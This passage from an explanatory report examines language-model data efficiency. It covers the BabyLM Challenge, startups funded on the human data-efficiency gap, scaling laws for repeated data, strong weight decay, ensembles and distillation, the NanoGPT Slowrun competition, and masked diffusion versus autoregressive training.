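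All of this assumes that the fitted formula holds far outside the range of the 2022 fit, whose largest model had 16 billion parameters. The limit also depends heavily on the exponents. If α and β were equal, it would be 2^(1/β), which is about 5 for the highest β among the published fits compared earlier (0.44) and about 200 for the lowest (0.13). The correction by Videau and colleagues, which raises the sum of the two penalties to a power, changes the fitted exponents. It does not change the expression for the limit, because runs with equal sums still have equal losses.

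Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. That seems right for the raw ratio of 130,000 under any of these constants. Larger models would nearly close the gap only if the lowest exponent were correct and sensory experience counted in full. The derivation also assumes a fixed training method. A method that learned more from the same text would have different constants, so the limit would not apply to it.

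### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023, a group of linguists and computer scientists has run the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to see how much a model can learn from the amount of language a child hears. Entrants train on at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. Warstadt and colleagues set the larger limit by multiplying the 2 to 7 million words a child hears each year by 12 years, which gives 24 to 84 million, and rounding up. A child hears 10 million words in the first two to five years. More than half of the first corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, including film subtitles, and the rest came from sources such as children's books and Wikipedia. In later years, entrants could build their own corpus within the word limit.

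The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical detail, and a model gets the pair right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability. EWoK uses a similar comparison to test basic knowledge of the world. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and developers train the model further on examples of each task before testing it. In 2025 the organisers also began to score how closely models resemble people, for instance by checking whether readers slow down at words a model gives a low probability.

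ELC-BERT won both text tracks in 2023. It is a BERT-style transformer, which learns to restore hidden words from the text on both sides, and each of its layers receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. After training on 100 million words, it scored 85% on BLiMP, against 84% for Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta trained on two trillion tokens. BLiMP covers only grammar, where even modest models do well, so this result doesn't show that ELC-BERT used its data 15,000 times as efficiently. On GLUE, Llama 2 led by 84% to 78%, even though ELC-BERT was trained on each task and Llama 2 was given only examples in its prompt.

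GPT-BERT won both text tracks of the 2024 challenge, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). It trains one transformer both to predict the next token and to restore hidden ones. To make the two tasks compatible, its developers had the network output each hidden token one position early, where an autoregressive model would predict it. They also replaced two thirds of the official corpus with educational web pages and synthetic textbooks. A much larger model, trained on far more than 100 million words, wrote the textbooks.

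The early winners trained on their small corpora many times over. ELC-BERT made over 450 passes in the Strict track and over 2,000 in Strict-Small, and in 2024 the organisers found a strong link between training compute and score. From 2025 they therefore capped the total number of words used in training, counting repeats, at ten times the word limit. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that hundreds of repetitions are implausible for a child and favour well-funded teams. The organisers left compute unlimited, partly because a child's brain may well do more computation than any entry. The lack of a compute limit also makes the challenge a useful benchmark for looped transformers, the subject of *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

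### Architecture, objective and compute

The organisers trained several baselines under the new cap, so we can use the 2025 results to estimate roughly how much each factor contributed. The scores below are averages over the language tasks.

| Model in 2025 | 100 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, purely autoregressive | 55.4 | 49.1 |
| GPT-BERT, 94% autoregressive training | 62.0 | 56.7 |
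| GPT-BERT, half and half | 62.7 | 57.3 |
| GPT-BERT, 94% masked training | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| Track winner | 58.4 | 58.3 |

Simple Diffusion, a masked diffusion model, won with 100 million words of training data. AMLM-Hard-Decay, a masked model whose training concentrates on the tokens it predicts badly, won with 10 million. Both build on GPT-BERT, but Simple Diffusion finished well behind the organisers' GPT-BERT baselines, and AMLM-Hard-Decay finished only a point ahead of them.

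When the organisers scored all three versions of GPT-BERT as masked models, changing the balance between the two objectives moved the score by a point at most. GPT-BERT's lead over GPT-2 is much larger, partly because this scoring uses the text on both sides of each predicted word. When Charpentier and colleagues scored the mostly autoregressive version from left to right, as they did GPT-2, it got 60.2 with 100 million words of training data, still 4.8 points ahead. The two models had the same corpus and number of passes, nearly the same objective and about the same size, so the remaining difference must come from architecture and training settings.

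It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the architecture. The peak learning rate was 140 times higher for GPT-BERT than for GPT-2, an untuned model that the organisers offered as a naive baseline. Wen and colleagues' retest of optimisers showed that a poorly tuned baseline can account for much of an apparent gain. The strongest entries in 2023 shared an improved BERT design, but every model with that design had also trained for a very large number of epochs, so the evidence doesn't separate the two effects.

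Extra compute explains a good part of the early wins. ELC-BERT scored 80% on BLiMP after 2,000 passes over 10 million words. In 2026, ten of the strongest Strict-Small models scored between 67% and 73% with ten passes, although the comparison is inexact because the test software had changed. Under the cap, Charpentier and colleagues no longer found a strong link between compute and score in the two text tracks, but the cap had also made the entries' compute more similar, which weakens any such link.

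Some methods modelled on how children learn have done poorly. The most popular has been presenting text in order of difficulty, which 13 of the 31 teams tried in 2023, mostly without consistent gains. Training on images together with text gave one 2023 entry a marginal gain over the organisers' 10-million-word baselines, but no entry in the separate image-and-text track of 2024 and 2025 beat the baselines there. Entries in the 2025 track for learning from a teacher model's feedback did no better than those in the Strict track. For 2026 the organisers moved both approaches into the text tracks. If seeing the world helps children learn language, as the argument about sensory experience holds, current architectures have yet to benefit from images in the same way.

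The most detailed account of the 2026 round comes from a team at Zhejiang University in China, whose AI system Qiushi Engine designed and ran its own experiments. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the system's models led the public Strict-Small leaderboard on 8 September with an average of 42.25 over nine tests, compared with 41.80 for the best model from another team. Qiushi Engine gained much of its advantage by restating training passages compactly and using the words saved for more text. It later masked nearby clues so that the model had to use information from further back. On everyday physical reasoning, the ten models compared in the paper scored 36% to 41%, close to the 37.5% expected from guessing.

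### How the models compare with people

On BLiMP, individual people agree with the expected answer about 90% of the time, and the pooled judgments of 20 people reach 96%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that GPT-BERT scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. It also cites studies in which children process grammar much like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. GPT-BERT, the best small model, therefore scores a few points below individual people after training on about twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard.

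Those few points can't be converted into a data multiplier, because none of the large models in the 2023 comparison reached 90%, so the comparison doesn't show how much text an ordinary model needs to reach that score. RoBERTa, an older masked model with a full-sized training corpus, scored 87%, and Llama 2 scored 84% after training on two trillion tokens.

BLiMP also makes the small models look better than they are. Bazin and colleagues report results on PoSH-Bench, which tests rarer constructions that linguists use to study how children learn grammar. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, where guessing gives 50%. Models did hardly better than chance at forming questions, and going from 10 to 50 million words did not help. The gap is wider outside grammar. EWoK scores have stayed only slightly above chance, which is also 50%, and models trained on 100 million words fall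 well short of children at recognising when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation.

Small models also seem to learn differently from children. GPT-2 models reached the same BLiMP score whether they trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia. Across the studies Bazin and colleagues reviewed, the share of speech in the corpus had no consistent effect.

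### Companies founded on the gap

Investors have nonetheless backed the idea that machines can learn as efficiently as people. Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith founded Flapping Airplanes in San Francisco in late 2025 and raised $180 million in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models, close to Patel's figure. It is considering new loss functions and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used to train nearly all neural networks.

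*AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised another $1 billion in October 2026 at a $6 billion valuation, four times its January valuation. The company had no product on sale. The only technical work Smith described was the company's own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, which would save compute rather than data. Neither Stanciuc nor The Decoder reports a measured gain in data efficiency.

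Other founders have similar plans. Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, started Core Automation to build models that need a hundredth of the data and keep learning from experience. He was seeking $500 million to $1 billion in funding. Thomas Reardon's company Flourish, which was reportedly raising about $500 million in May 2026, is also basing its AI on the brain, but its stated aim is to use less energy.

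This money is evidence of what investors believe. David Cahn of Sequoia, a venture firm that backed Flapping Airplanes, writes that there is only one internet "and we've run out of it", which is more than the disclosed training sets show. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, he also describes this kind of research as many bets, each unlikely to work, on projects that may take five to ten years.

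The human case supports the premise behind architectures meant to learn more per token. People become fluent from about a hundred million words, so learning a language doesn't inherently require trillions. This gives much less reason to expect that a modified transformer will learn from so few. A child acts, asks questions and has a body, and its brain may not learn by anything like gradient descent. Nobody knows which of these differences produces the advantage, and the BabyLM entrants who copied some of them mostly saw no improvement.

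Large developers have had little reason to close the remaining gap, so its size is not strong evidence against success either. Patel notes that they can afford to train a model very inefficiently when they spread the cost over billions of uses. Tworek said he left OpenAI because this kind of fundamental research was no longer a priority there.

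## Experiments that repeat a fixed dataset

A developer who can't get more text can still use more computation on the text they have, most simply by training on it several times. Since 2023, several groups have measured how much a standard transformer gains from this. Their results are the baseline a new architecture has to beat, because better training settings alone can considerably reduce the amount of data needed.

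### What a repeated token is worth

The first large study came from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on subsets of the web corpus C4, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. They kept the 2022 scaling law but replaced the number of training tokens with an effective amount of data, D′:

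D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and R* is a constant, fitted at about 15, that sets how fast repeated text loses its value. Four epochs are then equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much unique data, and 16 epochs to about 10.5 times as much. The limit for endless repetition is 16 times, because the exponential term goes to zero and leaves U(1 + R*). A developer with 10 trillion unique tokens could train on them for four epochs and do about as well as with 37 trillion unique tokens.

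In one direct comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion different tokens. Under either the 2022 constants or the refit, training on 12% to 18% fewer different tokens would raise the loss by the same amount, so the four passes were about as useful as one pass over 150 billion different tokens.

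The formula's main flaw is that it cannot predict harm from repetition. In practice, a model that sees the same documents too often overfits, memorising their details while its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in runs of 44 epochs and acknowledged that their formula does not cover it.

Later measurements are close to the 2023 formula for the first repetition but show less value in further ones. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, estimated the value of repeated text from measured one-epoch curves instead of a fitted law. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula puts that point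 at about 25 epochs. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

In estimating the stock of text, Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the usable text by up to five to allow for repetition. Chai and Xiong's half-value point implies a smaller factor at 20 tokens per parameter, where five or six epochs are worth a little over three times the unique text. A factor of five requires about ten epochs and heavy overtraining, at roughly the 214 tokens per parameter used for Llama 3-70B. The largest model Chai and Xiong measured had only 361 million parameters, so these figures are a long extrapolation.

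The best number of epochs also depends on model size. With a billion unique tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The order of the text matters too. Repeating one portion of the corpus several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with making the same number of passes over the whole corpus.

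### How more compute can raise the loss

The dependence on model size is central to Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They trained models with 15 million to a billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. Their law treats repeated tokens as if they were new and then adds a separate penalty for overfitting:

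L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P · (R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ

After one epoch, the last term, which is the penalty for repetition, is zero and the ordinary scaling law remains. With standard training settings, δ is about 1.7 and κ about 1.35, so doubling the extra epochs multiplies the penalty by about 3.2, and doubling the model size multiplies it by about 2.5. A model with 250 million parameters trained for eight epochs on 200 million tokens has a penalty of 0.135, which is large compared with the loss differences in most architecture comparisons. The new law explains 99% of the variation in loss among the runs that repeat data, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula refitted to the same runs.

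If the unique data are fixed, extra compute has to go into a larger model or more epochs, and both increase the overfitting penalty. Lovelace and colleagues showed this with 500 million unique tokens. They first followed the 2022 law, which ignores overfitting. At 10¹⁹ operations, this meant training a model with 390 million parameters for 8 epochs, and at twice the compute, one with 700 million parameters for 10 epochs. The loss rose from 2.94 to 3.02. Under their own law, which favors larger models and fewer epochs, they trained 700 million parameters for 5 epochs and then 2.2 billion for 3, and the loss fell from 2.92 to 2.88.

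That advice contradicts Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended putting more of the extra compute into epochs than into model size. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the earlier analysis, which came from the 2022 training runs and fitted the new runs poorly. When they refitted the constants to Muennighoff and colleagues' single-epoch runs, the 2023 formula also favoured larger models.

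Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that, under Lovelace and colleagues' law, the lowest attainable loss with 100 million unique tokens comes at around 10¹⁸ operations, which is very little compute, and that using more makes the result worse. The data can't explain this, because a developer can always leave spare compute unused. Something in the training recipe prevents the model from benefiting from the extra compute. Baron and colleagues attribute this to settings that stay fixed as the model and the number of epochs grow, above all weight decay.

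### Much stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it away from zero, which favours recurring patterns over details of a single document. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, meaning any constraint or noise that keeps a model from memorising its data. Many developers set it to 0.1, the value used for GPT-3, and that works well when each token appears once.

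Kim and colleagues tested how far weight decay should change when text is scarce. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and placed no limit on compute. Their baseline was a standard transformer trained for many epochs with the usual weight decay, and they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs separately for each model size. The baseline still overfitted, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The best baseline loss was about 3.75.

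They then tuned weight decay as well. The best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion, which is about 30 times the usual strength. Every increase in size now lowered the loss, following a simple curve with N in billions of parameters:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

An infinitely large model would thus reach 3.43, and the trained model with 1.4 billion parameters was already close to that. Correcting one neglected setting had made the trained model about twice as data-efficient as the baseline, with a data multiplier of 2.09, compared with 2.29 for the infinite limit.

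Lovelace and colleagues found the same effect in a different set of runs. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%. With 250 million unique tokens, increasing compute from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations lowered the loss only from 3.15 to 3.14 at a weight decay of 0.1, but from 3.13 to 3.01 at 1.0. In single-epoch training, however, the stronger weight decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget, so developers with plenty of text have good reason to use 0.1.

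Baron and colleagues tuned the settings at 110 combinations of dataset size (U), model size (N) and number of epochs (R), and found that the best weight decay for repeated training grows roughly as N^0.40 · R^0.66 and shrinks as U^0.87. Quadrupling the number of epochs, for example, raises the best weight decay by a factor of about 2.5.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026) found that adding another regulariser, called MIR, to strong weight decay lowered the loss further in models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The paper also raises the possibility that hiding random tokens during training works as regularisation, which matters for judging masked diffusion models.

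### Averaging separately trained models

Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further with ensembles. They trained several models on the same text, with different random starting parameters and a different order of documents, and averaged the models' outputs for each next token. With models of 300 million parameters each, the fitted loss approaches 3.34 as the number of models grows. Three of these models, with 900 million parameters in total, achieve a lower loss than 3.43, the limit for a single model of infinite size.

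A small example shows why averaging helps. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 40% and another gives it 10%. Their losses are 0.92 and 2.30, or 1.61 on average. The average of the two probabilities is 25%, which gives a loss of 1.39. Averaging probabilities never gives a higher loss than the average loss of the members, and the gain is larger when the members disagree and zero when they are identical.

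Models trained on little text disagree substantially because each has fitted chance details of its own training run. If these errors are independent, averaging K models divides the variance by K. Averaging two models then removes half of the variance, averaging five removes 80%, and adding more helps little. Kim and colleagues' measurements follow this pattern closely, and the remaining gap to the limit for large K shrinks roughly as 1/K. They also cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which the data contain several clues to the right answer and a single network tends to learn only one. Models that happen to learn different clues then complement each other.

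Both explanations fit the finding that the best members for a large ensemble are not the best single models. The best members train for about twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, so each overfits more, but their mistakes also differ more. Training them this way lowered the limit for models with 300 million parameters from 3.34 to 3.27. The variance explanation also suggests that the method helps less when text is abundant, because models then overfit less and averaging has less error to remove.

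The widely quoted 5.17-fold multiplier is an extrapolation to an ensemble of infinitely many models, each infinitely large. For each of four model sizes, Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of ensembles with up to five members and took its limit. They then fitted a second curve to those four limits, and its own limit is a loss of 3.17. A third curve, fitted to the baseline's losses on four dataset sizes, gives how much data the baseline would need to match that loss. The best ensemble they trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and its multiplier was 3.75.

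Even that took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ training operations, with the 16 epochs that their rule for ensemble members gives at this size. This is roughly 11,000 times as many operations as a compute-optimal run on the same 200 million tokens.

Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and estimated a gain of at least fivefold each time. Because the fitted exponents were nearly equal, they expect the gain to persist on larger datasets. The fitted floors, which the losses approach with unlimited data, lie between 1.89 and 1.96, a range of 0.07. At trillions of tokens, that much uncertainty in the loss makes the size of the gain almost impossible to determine.

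### Fitting an ensemble into one model

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one, can remove most of the extra computation needed to run an ensemble. Kim and colleagues generated unprompted text from an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models. They then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens.

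The best single model of that size had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32, and the distilled model 3.36. The distilled model therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the single model at an eighth of the ensemble's size. Its loss was also below the limit of 3.43 for a single model trained without distillation.

More surprisingly, distillation worked without an ensemble. A single model with 300 million parameters generated text to train a new model of the same design, and the new model reached a lower loss than its teacher, about 3.43, even though it had no new human text to learn from. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the student combines what its teacher learned with what it learns itself from a different random start, which makes it a kind of ensemble of two. The student's training data had to include the original text as well as the generated text to avoid model collapse.

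The models with lower loss also did better on benchmarks. Kim and colleagues chose their methods by loss alone, then tested them on PIQA, which covers everyday physical reasoning, and on SciQ and ARC-Easy, which cover school science. Their best ensemble outscored the best model with the usual weight decay by 9% on average.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues further trained Meta's Llama 3.2, an already trained model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They reported a data multiplier of 17.5.

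That figure depends heavily on the comparison. With the original settings, a model trained on 4 billion tokens scored 30.6%. Smaller batches and several epochs raised the score to 35.8%, and the ensemble added the rest of the improvement. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from better settings for a single model, but the model trained on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings. Retuning that model might well have raised its score, which would reduce the multiplier.

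### NanoGPT Slowrun

In February 2026 the AI research group Q Labs started a public competition on this problem, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). All entrants train on the same 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. The main track has a practical cap of 64 Nvidia H100 chips for seven days, about 100,000 times the compute of a simple one-epoch run. Other tracks allow eight chips for 15 minutes, one hour or two hours.

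Q Labs based its starting recipe on Kim and colleagues' results. The recipe used a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, a weight decay of 1.6 and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The model reached a loss of 3.402 in 47 minutes, for about $12, and Q Labs estimated that it was 2.4 times as data-efficient as a standard baseline. The next day, averaging eight such models lowered the loss to 3.264. A week later, an entrant trained each model in the ensemble partly to imitate the one before it, which helped lower the loss to 3.126.

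By 19 March the ensemble had reached 3.045. Q Labs announced a tenfold gain in data efficiency, saying that the ensemble, with 18 billion parameters in total, matched what a standard model would need a billion tokens to achieve. That entry used 16 chips for about 44 hours. By May the record was 3.001, set by a 68-hour run on 32 chips. At the price Q Labs gave for its first run, the May run would cost about $4,200, roughly 350 times as much as the starting recipe.

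*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), from Q Labs and Princeton, replaces many separate training runs with a few long ones. The learning rate rises and falls every two epochs, and a copy of the model is saved at each low point. After a warm-up period, each new copy also learns to imitate the previous one, and a final step uses held-out text to decide how much weight each copy gets. With 256 epochs in total, this method reached a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight independent models trained for the same total. Without the imitation step, the loss was 3.028. A longer version with 960 epochs reached 2.987, a multiplier of about 12.9.

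On the three benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used, Mandal and colleagues estimate an average multiplier of 16, with 13 for ARC-Easy and 20 for SciQ. These estimates are less reliable than the one based on loss, because the average accuracy of 66.0% is only 1.6 percentage points above that of the eight independent models, and the standard error on each test is at least one point. On PIQA, the longer version scored slightly lower than the shorter one, even though its loss was better.

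The one-hour track is more informative about architecture because entrants have little time to train ensembles. Between February and late April, its record fell from 3.402 to 3.195. By interpolation between the published multipliers, data efficiency rose from 2.4-fold to about 5.5-fold. Roughly half of the fall came from changes to the network, such as connecting early layers directly to late ones, adding gates to attention, or running some middle layers more than once. Together, these changes would multiply data efficiency by about 1.5. The other half came from training methods such as reshuffling the text every epoch and averaging a model's parameters during training.

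This is evidence that better designs can help when text is scarce, but the estimate is rough. Entrants added changes one after another, sometimes two at a time, and later entries used more of the permitted hour. Entrants also chose changes by the loss on the same text used to rank entries, so some of the smallest improvements may be due to chance.

### Different baselines

The multipliers from Slowrun look far larger than Kim and colleagues' until one compares the baselines.

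| Result | Unique tokens | Baseline | Data multiplier | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large model with strong weight decay | 200 million | Tuned repetition, usual weight decay | 2.09 | Trained model | Kim and colleagues |
| Ensemble of five large models | 200 million | Same | 3.75 | Trained models | Kim and colleagues |
| Infinite ensemble of infinitely large models | 200 million | Same | 5.17 | Fitted limit | Kim and colleagues |
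| Slowrun ensemble, March 2026 | 100 million | Standard language model | 10 | Trained models | Q Labs |
| Copies saved over 960 epochs | 100 million | nanochat | 12.9 | Trained models | Mandal and colleagues |

Kim and colleagues' baseline already repeats its data as often as is useful, but the Slowrun multipliers are measured against a run of nanochat, a simple open-source training program, that Q Labs describes as a one-epoch baseline. Part of the tenfold gain therefore comes from repeating the data. In Mandal and colleagues' own setup, a single model's loss fell from 3.802 after one epoch to 3.365 after four, which is lower than the loss of the entry rated at 2.4-fold. The winning ensembles also include network changes from the other tracks, so their results are not purely those of a standard transformer.

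Even Kim and colleagues' baseline can be improved. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step, substantially affects how well repeated training works. Packing the text into new sequences every epoch also helped, as did using the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them. Proposed architectures should therefore be compared with a transformer whose weight decay, batch size and number of epochs have been tuned. Some published gains would probably shrink in that comparison, as the gains of new optimisers did.

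### The cost at frontier scale

All of these datasets are tiny. Slowrun's 100 million tokens are about 1/300,000 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set, and Q Labs says how the winning methods behave at larger scale is an open question.

The models are also very large for the amount of text they train on. Kim and colleagues' largest had seven parameters for every unique token, whereas a compute-optimal model has one parameter for every 20 tokens. At seven parameters per token, a dataset of 10 trillion unique tokens would need a model with 70 trillion parameters. Training five such models for 16 epochs each would take about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, more than 600 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, and would provide the equivalent of about 27 trillion extra tokens.

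Less extreme versions would cost less, and Baron and colleagues offer a rule for when an ensemble becomes worthwhile. In their experiments, training two models instead of one pays once compute exceeds roughly

C = 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9

For 100 million unique tokens, the rule gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Above this level, their recipe kept improving as compute grew, reaching a loss just under 3.20 at 10²⁰ operations, whereas the older recipe with fixed settings never got below 3.35. For 10 trillion unique tokens, the rule gives 7 × 10²⁸ operations, about 140 times Grok 4's estimated training compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach that level around 2028. However, the rule was derived from datasets of at most 400 million tokens, and 10 trillion is 25,000 times larger.

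Time may be a tighter constraint than the number of operations. Training steps must run in sequence, so adding chips shortens a run only up to a point. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* finds that the best settings for unlimited compute can require impractically many steps. Its projection for a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens is explicitly an illustration, and its experiments do not cover mixtures of experts, the design of many of the largest current models. The members of an ensemble can train in parallel, but running the ensemble takes a lot of compute unless distillation works as well for large models as it did for one with 300 million parameters.

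These methods seem to need much less compute where text is already scarce. For the 4.18 billion tokens of public Nepali text that Arkios's developers could obtain, the threshold for an ensemble under Baron and colleagues' rule is about 3 × 10²² operations. That is some 30 times what Arkios used, but far below the compute of a leading general model. The methods may also suit specialised material such as mathematics, where Kim and colleagues saw their largest gain.

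## Experiments that change what the model is trained to predict

With strong weight decay or ensembles, the network still predicts each token from the ones before it, and it repeats the same prediction problems every epoch. Several groups have instead changed the task, mostly by using masked diffusion, which hides a random share of the tokens and trains the network to restore them. On small datasets, masked diffusion models have clearly beaten standard autoregressive ones, but later experiments suggest that most of this lead came from poor settings in the autoregressive models.

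### How masked diffusion works

An autoregressive model trained on the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", with each word counted as one token, learns to predict "cat" from "The", "sat" from "The cat", and so on up to "mat". These prediction tasks are the same in every epoch, so a large network can eventually memorise the answers.

In masked diffusion, the training program draws a random masking rate between 0 and 1, say 0.4, and hides each word with that probability, which might leave "The ___ sat on ___ mat". The network reads the whole line, including the words after each gap, and computes probabilities for the missing words. The program sums the loss over the hidden words only and divides it by the masking rate, so that lightly masked sentences carry as much weight as heavily masked ones. In the next epoch the rate might be 0.8 and only "sat" might remain, so the network would have to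 predict the other five words.

Six words allow 63 different sets of gaps, while left-to-right prediction gives at most six problems. In a passage of 2,048 tokens, a common length in these experiments, the same set of gaps will practically never recur. BERT learns in nearly the same way, as Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) point out in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*. Varying the masking rate, however, gives a model that can also generate text from scratch. It starts with nothing but gaps, fills in a few, usually those where it is most confident, and repeats.

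Models that predict hidden tokens are still transformers. In the main experiments, researchers gave them the same layers as models that predict the next token. The two kinds of model differed only in what they predicted and in whether attention could also use later tokens. The results are therefore evidence about training objectives and provide little evidence about architecture.

### A hundred epochs instead of four

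In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters. They used 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens of web text and trained for up to 800 epochs. They took their training settings, including the usual weight decay of 0.1, from Muennighoff and colleagues' study of repeated text.

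After one epoch of compute-optimal training on 100 million unique tokens, the autoregressive model had a much lower loss than the diffusion model, 7.07 against 10.65. With many more epochs, diffusion did better. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs, with no sign of overfitting, while the best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50.

They then fitted the 2023 formula for repeated text to both families. The constant R*, which sets how fast repeated text loses its value, was about 31 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. Repeated text was nearly as good as new for about 4 epochs with autoregressive models and about 100 with diffusion models. By the formula, 100 epochs on the same text are worth as much to a diffusion model as one epoch on about 91 times as much new text. For an autoregressive model, the figure is about 31 times. These figures compare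 each kind of model only with itself, so they don't show that a diffusion model learns more from any one epoch, and early in training it learns much less.

Diffusion therefore wins only above a certain amount of compute, which they estimated as

C = 192 × U^2.174

where U is the number of unique tokens. For 100 million tokens this is about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, some 16,000 times as many as one compute-optimal pass over the same text. For 10 trillion tokens it is about 3.5 × 10³⁰, or 7,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, though that extrapolates the formula to a dataset 100,000 times larger than any behind the fit. They also trained a diffusion model with 2.3 billion parameters on 500 million unique tokens for 130 epochs. It beat the best autoregressive model on seven of nine benchmarks, including SciQ, where it scored 79% against 68%.

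### The crossover

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) use "crossover" for the point in training at which a diffusion model overtakes an autoregressive model of the same size. In their main experiment, they trained one-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens in total, varying the number of unique tokens from 0.5 billion to 96 billion. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model with 1.5 billion, a data multiplier of about 3, and it was still improving. With more than about 1.5 billion unique tokens, the autoregressive model was still ahead when training ended.

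Higher-quality text also delayed the crossover. Larger models reached it sooner, partly because the autoregressive models got worse with size. On a billion unique tokens, going from one to eight billion parameters lowered the autoregressive models' scores but raised those of the diffusion models. Kim and colleagues saw the same symptom of overfitting in their baseline and eliminated it with strong weight decay.

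In the largest test, Ni and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, or 1.5 trillion tokens in total. The diffusion model began to outperform the other early in training on MBPP, a test of writing short programs, but only near the end on HumanEval, a similar test.

In another run, a diffusion model with a billion parameters made 480 passes over a billion tokens of ordinary web text. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and 33% on MMLU. The autoregressive scores were 41% and 29%. Guessing gives 25% on both tests, so the MMLU result is weak, but the HellaSwag score is high for a model trained on so little text. Diffusion models did overfit in other runs of up to 1,000 passes, and they overfit sooner when the model was larger or the dataset was smaller.

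### Explaining the advantage

Ni and colleagues propose three causes for the advantage of diffusion models over autoregressive ones. A diffusion model learns to predict text in any order, it uses far more computation on the same text, and hiding tokens at random turns each passage into many different training examples. To test the third cause, they hid between 10% and 90% of an autoregressive model's input tokens, and in other runs applied dropout at the same rates. Light noise helped, but even at the best setting the model performed much worse than the diffusion model. They concluded that the other two causes also matter.

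Prabhudesai and colleagues found no benefit from masking the input or from dropout in attention. Training an autoregressive model on the same text in several token orders did help, and with 16 orders its loss came close to that of a diffusion model.

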